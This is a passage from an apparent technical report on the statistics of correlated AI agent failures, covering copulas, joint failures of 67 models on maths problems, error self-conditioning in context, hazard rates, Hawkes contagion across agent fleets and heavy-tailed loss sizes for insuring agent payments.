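where *t*ᵥ₊₁ is the probability that a Student t variable with *ν* + 1 degrees of freedom falls below the value in brackets. With 4 degrees of freedom, *λ* is about 0.08 at zero correlation, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.63 at 0.9. With 10 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, it is only about 0.08. As *ν* increases, the random scale settles at 1 and the copula becomes Gaussian.

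Even uncorrelated margins have some tail dependence under a t copula, because they share the same scale. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, interpret the scale as a shock to every borrower's default threshold, caused by something like a shortage of cash across the banking system. For trading agents, the equivalent might be a turbulent market in which every price quote goes out of date faster than usual. Without correlation, though, the scale pushes margins up as often as down, so no more than about half of the transactions would be expected to fail on even the worst day.

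Heavy-tailed dependence can greatly increase the number of failures on a large portfolio's worst days. With a failure rate of 0.1% and a latent correlation of 0.2, the firm with 10,000 transactions a day has 281 failures or fewer on 99.9% of days under the Gaussian copula. Under a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom, the 99.9% level rises to about 1,780 failures. The average under the t copula is still 10 failures a day, because about 92% of days have none.

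### Equal correlations in credit portfolios

Frey and McNeil made this comparison for loans in a 2001 study. They varied only the copula, simulating a portfolio of 10,000 loans 100,000 times for each one. Every loan had a 0.5% chance of default, and the latent correlation was 0.038.

| Copula | Defaults not exceeded in 95% of cases | Defaults not exceeded in 99% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 109 | 157 |
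| t, 50 degrees of freedom | 153 | 261 |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | 239 | 589 |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 250 | 1,074 |

All four portfolios average 50 defaults. Someone who knew only the default rate and the latent correlation could therefore be wrong about the 99th percentile by a factor of almost seven.

Heavier-tailed dependence can also make a portfolio look safer at less extreme percentiles. For 10,000 loans with a default rate of 0.06%, the 95th percentile was 14 defaults under the Gaussian copula and only 3 under the t copula with 4 degrees of freedom. At the 99th percentile, the t copula gave more defaults, 126 compared with 21 under the Gaussian copula.

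However, copulas with the same latent correlation can produce different correlations between failures. For the 0.5% loans, the correlation between defaults is 0.0018 under the Gaussian copula and about 0.09, roughly fifty times as high, under the t copula with 4 degrees of freedom. Much of the difference in the table is therefore ordinary extra correlation, which would show up in the variance of past default counts.

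Frey and McNeil also ran the comparison with the failure correlation held fixed, and the gap nearly disappeared. The 99th percentile was 155 defaults under the Gaussian copula and 154 under a t copula with 100 degrees of freedom. But they could not include a copula with strong tail dependence, because a t copula with much heavier tails would have exceeded the target correlation even if the margins were uncorrelated.

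A 2003 paper reported that four models with the same default rate and failure correlation diverged only beyond about the 99th percentile. It concluded that the exact form of the model matters little once those two numbers are known. Hamerle and Rösch, in *Misspecified copulas in credit risk models*, similarly found that fitting the wrong copula can bias the estimated parameters and still give an adequate forecast of losses. A wrong latent correlation can partly offset the error from a wrong copula.

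This is less comforting for a firm that plans for one day in a thousand. Such a firm works in the region where the models disagree, as the earlier comparison of a shared shock, a beta-binomial and a threshold model showed. Frey and McNeil also calculated how bad things could be for a given failure rate *p* and probability *p*₁₂ that two given loans both default. In a large portfolio, the highest possible chance that every loan defaults together is

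(*p*₁₂ − *p*²) / (1 − 2*p* + *p*₁₂)

For the firm with a failure rate of 0.1% and a failure correlation of 0.0012, this is about 1.2 in a million. Those two numbers alone therefore can't rule out all 10,000 transactions failing on the same day about once in 2,300 years. Frey and McNeil do not consider this worst case realistic. In it, a shared shock makes every transaction fail on those rare days, and failures on all other days stay within ordinary variation.

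### What the Gaussian copula missed before 2008

The best-known failure of a Gaussian copula involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds whose losses fall on different groups of investors in a fixed order. Donnelly and Embrechts describe a typical CDO in which the safest group holds about 80% of the pool's value and loses income only after 20% of the pool has defaulted. The value of that group's share depends almost entirely on the chance of many defaults happening together.

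In 2000, the actuary David Li proposed that banks could use a copula to model when loans default. The Gaussian version was fast and, in its common form, needed only one correlation. By the end of 2004, all three main rating agencies had adopted it. Its lack of tail dependence made it a poor model of a crisis, in which defaults come in clusters. It also left out the economic causes of default, so a bank couldn't easily use it to estimate the effect of a fall in house prices.

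Traders could see a third problem in market prices. A single correlation should have fitted every layer of a CDO, but the safest layer always needed a higher correlation than the middle layers. We would expect this if investors feared joint defaults more than the Gaussian copula implied. *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) quotes an interviewee with a more mundane explanation, that investors would not bother to read the paperwork for a very small return.

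Several modellers, including two who had made important contributions to the copula, had criticised it to MacKenzie and Spears before the crisis. Banks kept using it partly because their accountants, risk controllers and trading partners did, and because traders' bonuses depended on profits calculated with it. Donnelly and Embrechts reject the popular claim that one formula caused the crisis. For example, banks that sold their loans on had less reason to check the borrowers, and no copula would have corrected that.

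### When 67 models fail on the same problem

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested whether copulas can predict joint failures of AI models. Chen wanted to know how much a customer could gain by sending each question to the most suitable model or by letting several models vote. Neither method can help with a question that every model gets wrong, so the rate of such questions sets a ceiling on accuracy.

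The main test used 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and much smaller models. All answered the same 330 competition mathematics problems in their own words, and a program checked the final answers. All 67 models were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%).

Chen then asked what different copulas would predict. The simplest was a Gaussian copula with one shared factor and one latent correlation, which averaged 0.78 across pairs of models. The second was a Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs. The third was a Clayton copula, which has tail dependence for low values. For two margins, its formula is

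*C*(*u*, *v*) = (*u*^−*θ* + *v*^−*θ* − 1)^(−1/*θ*)

A larger *θ* means stronger dependence, and *λ* is 2^(−1/*θ*). Chen's fitted value of *λ* was 0.69, which is very high.

| | All 67 models wrong |
|---|---|
| Measured | 5.2% |
| Clayton copula | 2.6% |
| Gaussian copula, separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% |
| Gaussian copula, one shared factor | 2.1% |

The measured rate is about 2.5 times the single-factor prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Using a single average correlation does not explain the gap, because allowing a separate correlation for each pair barely narrows it. The Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence does not explain it either, because the Clayton copula has strong tail dependence and still predicts only half of the joint failures. The separate correlations had to be adjusted slightly because the measured values could not all hold at once in a normal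 distribution. This lowered their average to 0.74, which may account for some of the gap in that row.

Tail dependence doesn't resolve the issue because it describes two margins at an increasingly extreme threshold, while Chen's test keeps the threshold fixed and increases the number of models. Under any smooth copula of this kind, each model has some chance of solving even the hardest problem, so with enough models one of them will succeed.

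Chen argues that some problems instead have a distinct "common mode" that defeats every model. In a simple version, all the models fail together with probability *π*, and otherwise each fails independently with probability *α*. The chance that all *m* models fail is then

*π* + (1 − *π*)*α*ᵐ

As *m* grows, the second term soon vanishes, leaving the first. The table compares this with a Clayton copula that has the same *λ* as Chen's. In both columns, each model fails 30% of the time, and the common mode has a 5% probability.

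| Number of models | All fail: Clayton copula | All fail: common mode |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 12% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 67 | 3.4% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 5% |

All 67 models fail together more often under the common mode than under the Clayton copula, even though a pair of models fails together more often under the Clayton copula. Measuring only pairs would therefore make the Clayton case look more dangerous.

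Chen's data follow the expected pattern. The single-factor copula necessarily predicted the correct joint failure rate for random pairs of models, because Chen had fitted it to pairs. It underestimated the rate for larger groups, and the gap grew with group size. For all 67 models, the measured rate was 2.5 times the prediction.

The common mode is a severe shared shock. The firm's shock in the previous section made 5% of transactions fail, whereas Chen's makes every model fail. But the data can't show that failure on these problems is certain, because if each model had an independent 99% chance of failing on such a problem, all 67 would still fail about half the time.

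Faulty grading could also produce a common mode, just as it can make a single agent seem to fail every time. In a smaller test on competitive programming, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems for which the checker accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models failed on 5 of the 63 problems, or 7.9%, which was 3.1 times the rate predicted by the single-factor copula and 1.7 times the rate predicted by the version with separate correlations. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although this evidence rests on only five problems.

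### Why pairs can't reveal joint failure

Pairwise correlations do not contain enough information to determine joint failures, so a better formula for converting one into the other would not help. Chen shows this with three models that each fail half the time. The table adds the independent case for comparison.

| Number of models that fail | First case | Independent | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|
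| 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |

In every column, any two models fail together exactly 25% of the time, so every pair looks independent. But all three never fail together in the first case, and they fail together 25% of the time in the second.

We can construct both cases by letting the first two models fail at random. In the first case, the third model fails when exactly one of the others does. In the second, it fails when both of the others fail or when neither does. A researcher who studied the models two at a time could not tell the two cases apart.

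If three models are interchangeable, four probabilities describe how many of them fail (zero, one, two or three). These probabilities must add up to 1, match each model's failure rate and match the rate at which pairs fail together. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so the probability that all three fail can still vary within some range. Adding more models adds unknowns but no equations.

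This is an old result in probability, as Chen acknowledges, but it limits what an insurer can learn from the measurements of shared mistakes, most of which compare two models at a time. Gaussian and Clayton copulas both fill in the missing information by assumption. The only way to learn the joint failure rate from data is to count how often the whole group fails.

### The wrong correlation

Pairwise correlations can also mislead if a modeller enters the failure correlation into a Gaussian copula, which needs the latent correlation. Across Chen's 67 models, the failure correlation averaged 0.53 and the latent correlation averaged 0.78. Using 0.53 instead of 0.78 lowers the predicted rate of joint failure from 2.1% to 0.16%, which makes the measured rate 32 times the prediction instead of 2.5 times.

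Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis contained this mistake. Most of the 32-fold gap came from using the wrong input, but a reader who saw only the gap might have concluded that Gaussian copulas are useless for AI models. The mistake would be worse for payments, because the two correlations are much further apart when failures are rare, as in the earlier threshold example.

### From mathematics problems to payments

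The measured rate is based on only 17 joint failures, so its 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, and the lower end is not far above the Clayton prediction of 2.6%. A second, harder set of mathematics problems gave a similar result, with all 67 models wrong on 13 of 298. The measured rate there was 8.3 times the single-factor prediction, but Chen attributes most of the increase over the first set to a lower fitted correlation. At the first set's correlation, the ratio would be 3.3.

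How often all models fail together depends heavily on the form of the question. Chen found that, of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, there were none that all 52 models got wrong. Guessing probably explains much of this, since 52 models guessing independently among four options would all be wrong only about 3 times in 10 million.

To check whether the subject mattered, Chen removed the answer options and asked 18 models to answer the same science questions in their own words. All 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%. Five language models graded the answers, and the joint failure rate ranged from 3.8% when one grader's approval was enough to 24.1% when all five had to approve.

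When several models can only approve or reject an invoice, one of them may reject a forgery by luck. An agent that has to work out the correct amount, account and date will rarely succeed by luck, because it has far more ways to be wrong.

Chen's test, like the earlier tests of shared mistakes, gave every model the same question, so the 5.2% does not measure the chance that a whole day's payments fail. The figure matters most to a firm that uses several models to check the same payment, because adding another model would not help against a trick that works on all of them.

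### Does stress come in degrees or switch on?

To choose between a heavy-tailed copula and a shared shock, a firm can first consider what would cause its worst days. A t copula suits causes that vary in degree, such as market turbulence, server load and the difficulty of incoming work, because the same random scale can represent both mildly bad days and terrible ones. A shared shock is better for events that either happen or don't, such as a revoked password, a faulty update or a forged invoice that every AI model accepts, because months of quiet days reveal almost nothing about how bad such an event would be.

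Daily failure counts can help distinguish the two models. If the firm's only danger is the shock on one day in 2,000, ordinary days will have up to about 25 failures and a very rare day will have around 500. Days with 100 or 200 failures should almost never happen. Under the t copula with a latent correlation of 0.2, such days are part of a continuous range, with more than 210 failures on about 1% of days and more than 1,780 on 0.1%. A few moderately bad days of different sizes are therefore evidence that stress comes in degrees. A record with no bad days fits either model, so the firm then has to consider whether each possible cause could occur in a mild form.

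Some causes do both, such as Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025, which began suddenly but became much worse after a later change. A firm can model a fault like this as a shared shock of random severity that starts abruptly and may affect anything from a few transactions to most of them.

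## Can one failure make the next one more likely?

In contagion, one failure raises the risk of later ones. If an agent saves the wrong bank details for a supplier and then pays five invoices from that record, correcting the record after the first payment would keep the other four from going to the wrong account. In the models so far, a failure is only a symptom of bad conditions. It suggests that the day is a bad one, but undoing it would not prevent any other failures.

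One failure can make another more likely in several ways. An agent's context, the text that its model reads before each step, usually includes the agent's own earlier actions, so a mistake can influence every later step. Notes that an agent keeps for future sessions can carry the mistake into those sessions too. An agent that retries a failed payment may repeat the mistake, or pay twice if the first payment actually went through. An agent may also pass a wrong record to other agents, which then act on it. In a market, one mistaken sale can lower the price enough to make other agents sell. Those sales can cause losses, but they are failures only if they breach what the agents' users authorised.

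### Mistakes that stay in the context

The best evidence that one failure makes the next more likely comes from experiments on context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

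Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a drop in accuracy meant new mistakes rather than an old one carried forward. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history had no errors, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Because the researchers chose the earlier errors themselves, no hidden cause can explain the link between those errors and the new ones. They call this effect self-conditioning.

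Larger models were still more likely to make errors after earlier mistakes, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not. The thinking versions of Qwen3 kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For non-thinking models, deleting older turns from the context helped, while asking the model to check its own work gave mixed results.

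Reasoning gives less protection when the earlier mistake is a failed attempt at the same problem. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models by showing them one or two wrong solutions and telling them to check each one before they tried again. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20 percentage points. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, seeing one wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, from 52% to 19%. The strongest models lost much less. Across four contests, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points after one wrong solution, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most 4.

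The smaller models usually still did worse when the prompt said that the earlier solution was wrong. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous answer, its accuracy fell, whereas the accuracy of a majority vote among fresh attempts rose with each attempt added. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports drops of 10–42% after one earlier mistake and 24–62% after five. A firm whose agent has failed should therefore let it retry from a clean context, after checking that the original payment did not go through.

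An agent can also carry one mistake forward without making any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a small model, Qwen3-8B, process a ledger and number each record. Partway through, Serval changed one number in the model's history to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high about 20 records later. When each new message included a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two records. For a payment agent, the equivalent protection is to read the account balance from the bank before each payment instead of relying on its own last figure.

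How often this happens in realistic work is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search in an endless loop. The percentages are rough judgments about runs that had already failed, so they don't measure how much an early mistake raises the chance of a later one.

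### Do agents fail more or less as a task goes on?

If one mistake makes another more likely, the failure rate should rise during a long task. The evidence comes mainly from METR, which tests how long a task AI agents can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long a human takes to complete it, and reports each agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

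Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted well with a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent would then have a half-life, and doubling a task's length would square its chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

Ord soon changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to the same kind of data. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

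0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

A *k* of 1 gives Ord's constant rate. The rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

| Task length | Success: constant rate | Success: falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth of the 50% horizon | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| One-tenth | 93.3% | 84.0% |
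| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6.3% | 20% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6.3% |

For the same 50% horizon, an agent with a falling failure rate is more reliable on very long tasks and less reliable on short ones than an agent with a constant rate. Most payments are short tasks that must almost never fail. If an agent's 50% horizon is ten hours, it is 99% reliable on tasks of up to about nine minutes under the constant rate, but only up to about 31 seconds under the falling one. Both figures are extrapolations, and Ord notes that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the falling-rate (Weibull) curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

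The average failure rate across many tasks can fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, and neither rate changes. The average rate starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most of the hard tasks have failed, about 95% of the surviving tasks are easy, and the average rate is 1.5%. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

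Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any Weibull curve with *k* below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, or even from a mixture of tasks whose rates all rise. Better measurements of the same curve would not distinguish between these explanations, because each task appears at only one length.

Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate rises during a task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of an equally difficult 60-minute task succeeds. If the rate rises, the second half-hour is riskier than the first, so the chance that both short runs succeed should be higher than the chance that the long run does.

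Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older of two datasets, the five strongest models showed a rising rate. The evidence for a rise was weaker in the newer dataset, and it disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that humans had been timed on. The test also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If they are harder, the rate would appear to rise even if no mistake led to another.

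Serval's ledger shows how an error rate can rise without one error causing another. The model also had to flag any record it had already seen, much as a payment agent must avoid paying an invoice twice. Its error rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. But the task had become harder, because repeats after 150 or 300 steps could appear only later in the run. Among repeats after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It also raised far more false alarms late in the run, perhaps because it had more old records to confuse with new ones.

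### Switching between normal and faulty regimes

A two-state Markov chain is a simple model of an agent that goes wrong for a while. Before each transaction, the agent is in either a normal or a faulty state, and its chance of switching depends only on its current state.

Suppose an agent fails 0.05% of the time in the normal regime and 10% of the time in the faulty one. It enters the faulty regime about once in 10,000 transactions and has a 2% chance of leaving after each transaction, so it stays for 50 transactions on average. It spends about 0.5% of its time in the faulty regime, and its overall failure rate is almost exactly 0.1%, the same as for the firm with 10,000 transactions a day. Half of all failures occur in the faulty regime. After a failure, the chance that the next transaction also fails is about 4.9%, or roughly 50 times the average.

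The failure correlation between neighbouring transactions is only about 0.05, but it fades slowly, by 2% with each further transaction. Over a long run, these small correlations raise the variance in the number of failures to 5.8 times the binomial variance. The successive missions that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested had correlations of up to about the same size, but these had little effect on the variance because they didn't last as long. A test that compares only neighbouring transactions can therefore miss most of the risk.

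In this model, failures are evidence of the faulty regime but do not cause it. A modeller can add contagion by letting each failure raise the chance of switching to the faulty regime. In the extreme case of Serval's altered count, a single error started a faulty regime that never ended on its own during the test.

### When each failure triggers others

The Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, represents contagion directly. At time *t*, the failure rate is

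*μ* + *b* · Σ *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

Here *μ* is the rate of failures that start on their own, and the sum covers all earlier failures, at times *t*ᵢ. The function *g* describes how quickly a failure's effect fades, and the area under it is 1, so each failure directly triggers *b* others on average. These are called its offspring, and they can trigger more failures in turn. *FoE* (2026) similarly describes the errors in a model's written reasoning as trees that grow from a root error, and reports that correcting a later error rarely stops the growth unless someone also corrects the root.

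If *b* is below 1, a failure that starts on its own leads to a cluster with an average size of

1 + *b* + *b*² + … = 1/(1 − *b*)

The long-run variance of the failure count depends on the average squared cluster size, which gives large clusters more weight. If the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean *b*, that average is 1/(1 − *b*)³. The mean count depends on the average cluster size, 1/(1 − *b*), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1/(1 − *b*)².

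The earlier models of the firm with 10,000 transactions a day had an average of 10 failures a day and a variance of about 130, a ratio of 13. A Hawkes process has the same ratio if *b* is about 0.72. In that process, an average of 2.8 failures a day start on their own, and each grows into a cluster averaging 3.6 failures, including the first.

If every cluster finishes on the day it starts, the firm has no failures on 6% of days and 91 or fewer on 99.9% of days. The chance of more than 50 failures is about 1.3%, almost the same as under the threshold model. But the chance of more than 400 is about 6 in 10¹¹, compared with 1 in 2,000 under the shared shock with the same variance. At this value of *b*, the probability of a very large cluster falls by about 5% with each failure added to its size, so chains almost always end before they reach hundreds of failures.

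That protection disappears as *b* approaches 1. The table keeps the number of failures that start on their own at 2.8 a day.

| Offspring per failure (*b*) | Average cluster size | Expected failures a day | Variance-to-mean ratio | Chance of more than 50 | Chance of more than 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 4 | 0.002% | below 1 in 10³⁵ |
| 0.72 | 3.6 | 10 | 13 | 1.3% | 6 in 10¹¹ |
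| 0.9 | 10 | 28 | 100 | 14% | 0.3% |

Increasing *b* by 25%, from 0.72 to 0.9, makes a day with more than 400 failures tens of millions of times as likely. When *b* is 1, every cluster still ends eventually, but the average cluster size is infinite and about 4% of clusters exceed 400 failures. When *b* is above 1, some clusters would never end in an unlimited portfolio. In practice, they stop when the firm runs out of transactions or someone intervenes.

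Unlike the forms of dependence in the earlier sections, contagion also raises the average number of failures. If *b* were zero, this firm would have 2.8 failures a day instead of 10. A firm that estimates its failure rate by testing single transactions, each with a clean context, could therefore underestimate even its expected loss.

### Contagion between agents

Some agents in a fleet spread failures more than others. To model this in continuous time, Nagaraj and Lee replace *b* with a matrix whose entries give the average number of failures that one failure at agent *j* directly triggers at agent *k*. The fleet is stable only if the matrix's spectral radius, which measures how fast a chain of failures grows from one generation to the next, is below 1. If all agents are alike, the spectral radius is the average number of failures that one failure directly triggers across the whole fleet,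 and the long-run failure rate per agent is again *μ*/(1 − *b*).

Their simulations matched this formula to within 1% over most of the stable range. They excluded the result at *b* = 0.95 because it varied too much from run to run. A firm estimating *b* from its own records would have the same difficulty when *b* is this high, which is also when the estimate matters most.

Nagaraj and Lee also show that dividing a uniform fleet into *m* isolated groups divides *b* by *m*. A fleet with a *b* of 1.5 is unstable, but two isolated halves would each have a *b* of 0.75. This result assumes that the links within each group stay as strong as before. If each agent sent as many messages as before, but only within its own half, *b* could stay at 1.5. Isolation would then protect the other half of the fleet but would not stop the outbreak where it began.

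A firm also has to count every route by which failures spread between agents. In another of their simulations, each infected agent infected an average of 0.8 others through shared software, a rate that is stable on its own. Agents could also talk each other into harmful actions, which added another 0.4. The total rose to 1.2, and a large outbreak reached 31% of the fleet. The two numbers can be added only if an agent that has been talked into a harmful action can then spread the problem by both routes. Otherwise, the fleet stays stable as long as each number is below 1.

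The continuous-time chapter describes two problems with calculating risk period by period. A model that records only whether a period contained a harmful action misses any further harmful actions in that period. If such actions arrive independently at an average of one per period, the true number is, on average, 1.58 times the model's count. Calculating expected shortfall step by step can also give a different result from calculating it on the total loss. In a two-period example by Nagaraj and Lee, the step-by-step result was 49% higher because that method assumes that a terrible second period follows a terrible first one.

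They propose a different measure, (1/*δ*) · log E[e^(*δL*)], where *L* is the loss and a larger *δ* gives more weight to bad outcomes. The result is the same whether a firm calculates it in one step or several. However, it is infinite for some common models of loss size, including the lognormal, unless losses are capped.

### Contagion or a hidden common cause?

Researchers often can't tell contagion from a hidden common cause using records of failures alone, because both produce clusters. Economists have studied this problem for years using data on company bankruptcies.

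In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) tested whether known risk factors could explain why US companies' defaults clustered between 1979 and 2004. They estimated each company's chance of default from conditions at the time and assumed that defaults were otherwise independent. To allow for good and bad years, they divided the period into intervals with the same number of expected defaults, such as eight. If the assumption held, the number of actual defaults per interval would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of eight, in recessions as well as booms. The data did not fit this distribution, as defaults were somewhat more clustered than the model predicted.

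This result rejected two assumptions jointly, so either defaults spread from one company to another or the model had left out something that many companies shared. In *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) tested the second possibility by adding a hidden factor, called frailty, that raises or lowers many companies' risk at once. They found strong evidence for it. Estimates of extreme losses that relied only on observable factors were too low by a factor of about ten.

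In *Exploring the sources of default clustering* (2018), Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler tested a model with observable factors, a hidden factor and contagion. They rejected the view that the shared factors alone explained the clustering of defaults, and found strong evidence of contagion. After accounting for all three, they found no significant clustering left.

Timing makes this separation possible. In models like the one in Giesecke, Spiliopoulos and Sowers (2013), a default immediately raises other companies' risk, and the effect then fades. A hidden factor would not be expected to jump when a company defaults. But the distinction depends on how the hidden factor is modelled, and the two causes can overlap. Schwenkler notes in *Exploring the sources of loan default clustering using survival analysis with frailty* that economists now partly interpret frailty as contagion through information,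 because investors who see one company in distress may become less willing to lend to others.

Firms that run AI agents can test experimentally whether one failure makes another more likely, whereas economists can't bankrupt companies at random to measure the effect on their rivals. In a test environment, a firm can insert a wrong record into some agents' contexts, leave the other agents alone and compare their later failures. Both Sinha and colleagues and Serval did this with single agents. For fleets, Nagaraj and Lee suggest varying which agents are allowed to contact each other, because total failure counts aren't enough to tell the possible causes apart.

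### What stopping can achieve

The cause determines which response works. If the firm's failures follow the Hawkes process, stopping every chain at its first failure would reduce the average from 10 failures a day to 2.8 and make a day with more than 50 practically impossible. Preventing only half of the direct offspring would reduce *b* to 0.36, the average to 4.3, and the variance-to-mean ratio from 13 to about 2.5.

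Resetting the agent that failed may be enough to stop further failures, provided the firm also removes the wrong record from the agent's memory and from any other agent that received it. If the record remains, the failures will resume when the agent restarts.

Resetting one agent does not fix a faulty update that affects all of them. Stopping every agent that uses the update helps if payments go out one after another, as in the earlier example of a shared shock. But if the firm sends all 10,000 payments in one batch, about 500 will fail before anyone can react to the first failure. To limit that loss, the firm has to act before the batch goes out, for example by sending a small trial batch or capping how much money can leave at once.

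## What happens to the tail when losses differ in size?

The models so far assign the same loss to every failure. But an agent that pays the wrong supplier might lose $20 or $20,000, and a reserve has to cover the total lost, however many failures caused it. When losses vary this much, a single failure can cause a very large loss for the day.

### From counts to totals

Actuaries describe the total with a compound sum, which adds up a random number of losses of random size:

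*S* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … (*K* terms)

Here *K* is the number of failures and each *X* is the loss from one of them. If the losses all follow the same distribution and are independent of each other and of *K*, the mean and variance, as Shevchenko (2010) gives them in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, are

E[*S*] = E[*K*] · E[*X*]

Var(*S*) = E[*K*] · Var(*X*) + Var(*K*) · E[*X*]²

The term with Var(*X*) comes from differences in size, and the term with Var(*K*) comes from changes in the number of failures.

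Hua and colleagues simulated the Agentic Risk Standard with payments drawn from a lognormal distribution with a median of about $55, a mean of about $112 and a standard deviation of about $201. They assumed that an uncovered failure loses the whole payment. If the firm with 10,000 transactions a day makes payments of these sizes and averages 10 failures a day, it expects to lose about $1,120 a day. The table shows the standard deviation of its daily loss when failures are independent and when they cluster as in the earlier models, where the daily count had a variance of about 130.

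| | Every failure costs $112 | Lognormal sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | $355 | $729 |
| Clustered failures | $1,280 | $1,430 |

When losses are independent, varying their sizes multiplies the variance by 4.2 and so roughly doubles the standard deviation. Without collateral, the simulated underwriter's wallet had a standard deviation of roughly $3,700, but the figure would have been about $1,800 if every job had put $112 at stake.

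Varying loss sizes add the same amount to the variance whether failures cluster or are independent, but this matters less when they cluster because the number of failures already varies so much. Pooling more transactions also reduces the effect of size. With a million independent transactions a day, the standard deviation of the firm's loss falls from 65% of the mean to 6.5%. If the transactions share a failure rate that varies, pooling can't reduce the standard deviation below a certain percentage of the mean.

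Variation in loss size affects the tail more than it affects the standard deviation. If every failure cost $112, the firm would lose no more than about $2,400 on 99.9% of days. With lognormal sizes, that level rises to roughly $6,000.

### Two distributions that look alike

A Pareto distribution has a heavier tail than a lognormal. The chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*θ*/*x*)^*α* for *x* of at least *θ*

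where *θ* is the smallest possible loss and *α* is the tail index. A smaller *α* means a heavier tail. The mean is infinite if *α* is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite if *α* is 2 or less.

With *α* = 1.5 and *θ* = $37.40, the Pareto distribution has the same mean as the lognormal, $112, and almost the same median, $59. The two distributions also give nearly the same chance of a loss above $1,000 and differ only above that amount.

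| Loss from one failure | Lognormal | Pareto, *α* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1,000 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 140 |
| Above $10,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Above $100,000 | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 140,000 |

A firm with a few hundred past losses could hardly tell these distributions apart. But under the Pareto distribution, its loss on the worst day in a thousand is about $18,500, three times the lognormal figure.

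Records of real machine payments don't show which is closer. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days on one blockchain, Base, with a mean of $0.055, about one two-thousandth of the simulated mean. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how unevenly the value of such payments was spread across payers over 280 days. It found a Gini coefficient of 0.989, on a scale from 0, where all payers spend the same, to 1, where one payer spends everything. A Pareto distribution that unequal would have a tail index of only about 1.01.

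However, these are totals per payer, and Ling and colleagues also found that at least 54% of the value came from wallets that paid themselves or from closed loops of linked wallets. A curve fitted to these records would mostly describe operators moving their own money. It would also describe the size of payments, but an insurer needs to know the size of losses.

The closest evidence on losses comes from other fields. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list studies that estimate the tail index of cyber losses at between 0.6 and 0.7. For banks' operational losses, which include fraud and processing errors, one study of eight business lines found indices from 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two significantly so.

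### One huge loss or many ordinary ones

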